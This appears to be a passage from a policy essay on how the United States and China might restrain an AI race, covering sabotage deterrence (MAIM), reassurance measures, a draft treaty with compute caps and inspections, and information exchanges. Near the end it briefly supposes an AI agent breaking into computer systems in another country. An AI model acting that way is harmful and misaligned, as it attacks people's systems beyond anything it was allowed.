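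AI Frontiers gives an example of surprise from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. American policymakers and AI developers said they had not expected it. The commentary also warns that American analysts might make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was racing for superintelligence.

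Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which has an interest in showing that governments could verify a halt. That makes their list of gaps more credible than their confidence that inspectors could close them. No one knows what share of secret projects an intelligence service would catch, so the 90 percent in the calculation is an assumption.

For now, a simple limit on building the largest data centres might work because they take months to build and each side could see from outside when the other started construction. But companies also use these buildings to serve existing models to paying customers, so the limit would hold back ordinary business as well as the AI race. A promise to restrict only dangerous training would disrupt less business but be much harder to check.

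### Sabotage instead of a promise

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because states expect this, they have less reason to try.

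In the repeated game, detection reduces the expected prize only if the rival can then sabotage the attempt. In the table, every detected attempt fails. If a rival instead detects 90 percent of attempts but can stop only two-thirds of those, 60 percent fail, the expected prize rises from 5 to 20, and the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.89.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether states could reliably prevent AI progress by sabotage, and argues that they would struggle to define and monitor the activities that should trigger an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

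False alarms would be far more dangerous under MAIM than in an ordinary arms agreement. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 5 percent of years, and the other side's intelligence service detects 90 percent of these bids but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the remaining years. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, but one that waited for better evidence might act too late to stop a real bid.

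Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If so, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not governments endorse it, and the practical task is to make it more stable. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes great powers will ignore each other's progress, but states would still have the problem of knowing when to act.

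Stable deterrence would also require much agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to communicate, develop verification and distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones. At a minimum, the two governments would have to tell each other what they would attack. They could do that orally, but a mistake about the wording could start a war.

### Reassurance from the stronger side

Patell and Guest consider a more modest promise. The United States would remain free to develop powerful AI but would commit not to threaten other countries' survival with it. This would protect its lead while giving China less reason to attack American data centres or start a preventive war.

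The promise is hard to make believable. The United States would benefit from reassuring China whether or not it meant to keep its word, so a private assurance proves very little. Even a gesture that requires a large sacrifice may not help, because an aggressive government would willingly make the same sacrifice if it gained enough time to win, and it would benefit more from the delay than a sincere government would. China would also have to judge future presidents, who might want different things once they had overwhelming power.

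Patell and Guest's more ambitious solution is for the United States to place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is one of the few ways to create a penalty close to the 45 in the calculation. But a powerful United States might take the chips back by force, and they might be worth little compared with world dominance. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such a measure today.

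They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy a rival. In that case, public commitments, continuing talks and stronger congressional control over the use of force could together reduce the danger enough to prevent a war. Most of these measures are public or written, so they give little support for relying on an oral promise alone. They also do not address China's own wish to win the race.

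### Why inspections need written terms

Where satellites and spies cannot reveal enough, the two governments could let inspectors in instead. The complete draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows how much the governments would have to settle first.

- No one may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
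- Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility.
- A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, and faces at most 20 such inspections a year.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this detail. The parties would not trust each other, so each would need to check compliance to its own satisfaction. Numerical caps avoid disputes over vague words. Satellites and other national intelligence would not detect every dangerous violation. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot identify a violation until governments have defined one.

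The draft also answers the objection that a treaty is too slow for AI. A technical body could lower the computing limits immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each would have a veto.

Searching a suspected site requires the consent of the whole council, so the suspected country could veto the search. A veto would be suspicious, but the other side would still not know what was in the building. The Iran nuclear deal gave Iran no such veto.

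As in the Iran deal, the two governments could put the same limits and inspection procedures in a nonbinding text. Making the agreement binding might matter more for the draft's rules on withdrawal and enforcement. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Parties would also agree not to retaliate if others justifiably sabotaged or bombed a violator's AI projects. A treaty would probably not restrain a nuclear power whose data centres were under attack, but a nonbinding text would give it even less reason to accept the attack.

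Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and outline a path that begins informally. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration, which might include a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential data every year and give notice of large training runs. They would adopt formal limits only after testing ways to verify how chips are used. By November 2026 the United States and China had a declaration about nuclear decisions and a promised incident channel, but had not announced a data exchange.

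### Between an oral promise and a treaty

Barnett also suggests that the two governments begin by sharing information, such as the locations of major data centres and updates on what their unreleased systems can do. This would build some trust and help each side judge whether the other was approaching a dangerous capability. Locations are easier to share because satellites already reveal many of them. Reports on unreleased systems would be more useful but would expose the lead that the stronger side wants to hide.

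Governments can combine such exchanges with several forms of agreement.

| Form | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten promise | Speed, secrecy and freedom to change course | An agreed limit, and any check beyond each side's own intelligence |
| Parallel statements with data exchange | Speed, and each side's control over its own wording | Some secrecy, common definitions, and proof of what the chips are doing |
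| Nonbinding text with verification | An agreed limit and inspections, without a Senate vote on a treaty | Much more secrecy, and a legal claim if the other side breaks its word |
| Treaty with verification | An agreed limit, inspections and a legal claim | Speed, secrecy and an easy exit |

Washington and Beijing might issue parallel statements that developers on their territory will give notice before very large training runs, and then exchange lists of their biggest data centres. Neither would have to sign a common cap or admit to being behind. The lists would also make intelligence more useful, because a large data centre is not suspicious in itself but would be if its government had left it off the list.

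The presidents' 1991 announcements included no such exchange. Even accurate lists would leave the main problem unsolved, because each side would know where the other's chips were but not whether they were training a forbidden model. Two governments writing separate statements might also differ on what counts as a "large" training run.

A nonbinding text with verification could settle the definitions and let inspectors examine what the chips were computing. It is the least formal option that deals directly with the detection problem. It would suit a president who wanted inspections but could not get 67 votes in the Senate. But the next president could abandon it as quickly as Trump left the Iran deal, and a country that had delayed its AI programme for years could not easily recover the lost time.

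The Iran deal also relied on an existing safeguards agreement and an experienced inspectorate, and AI has neither. Someone would have to train inspectors and develop reliable ways to distinguish training AI models from ordinary use without exposing a company's secrets. American companies would have to admit Chinese inspectors, and a nonbinding text could not oblige them to, so Congress might have to pass a law, as it did for the diamond trade.

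Incident reports raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. A short nonbinding text could define which incidents to share and name the offices responsible. Sharing these reports would reveal much less than a chip inspection and would give the two governments some practice in checking each other's account of an event that both could partly see.
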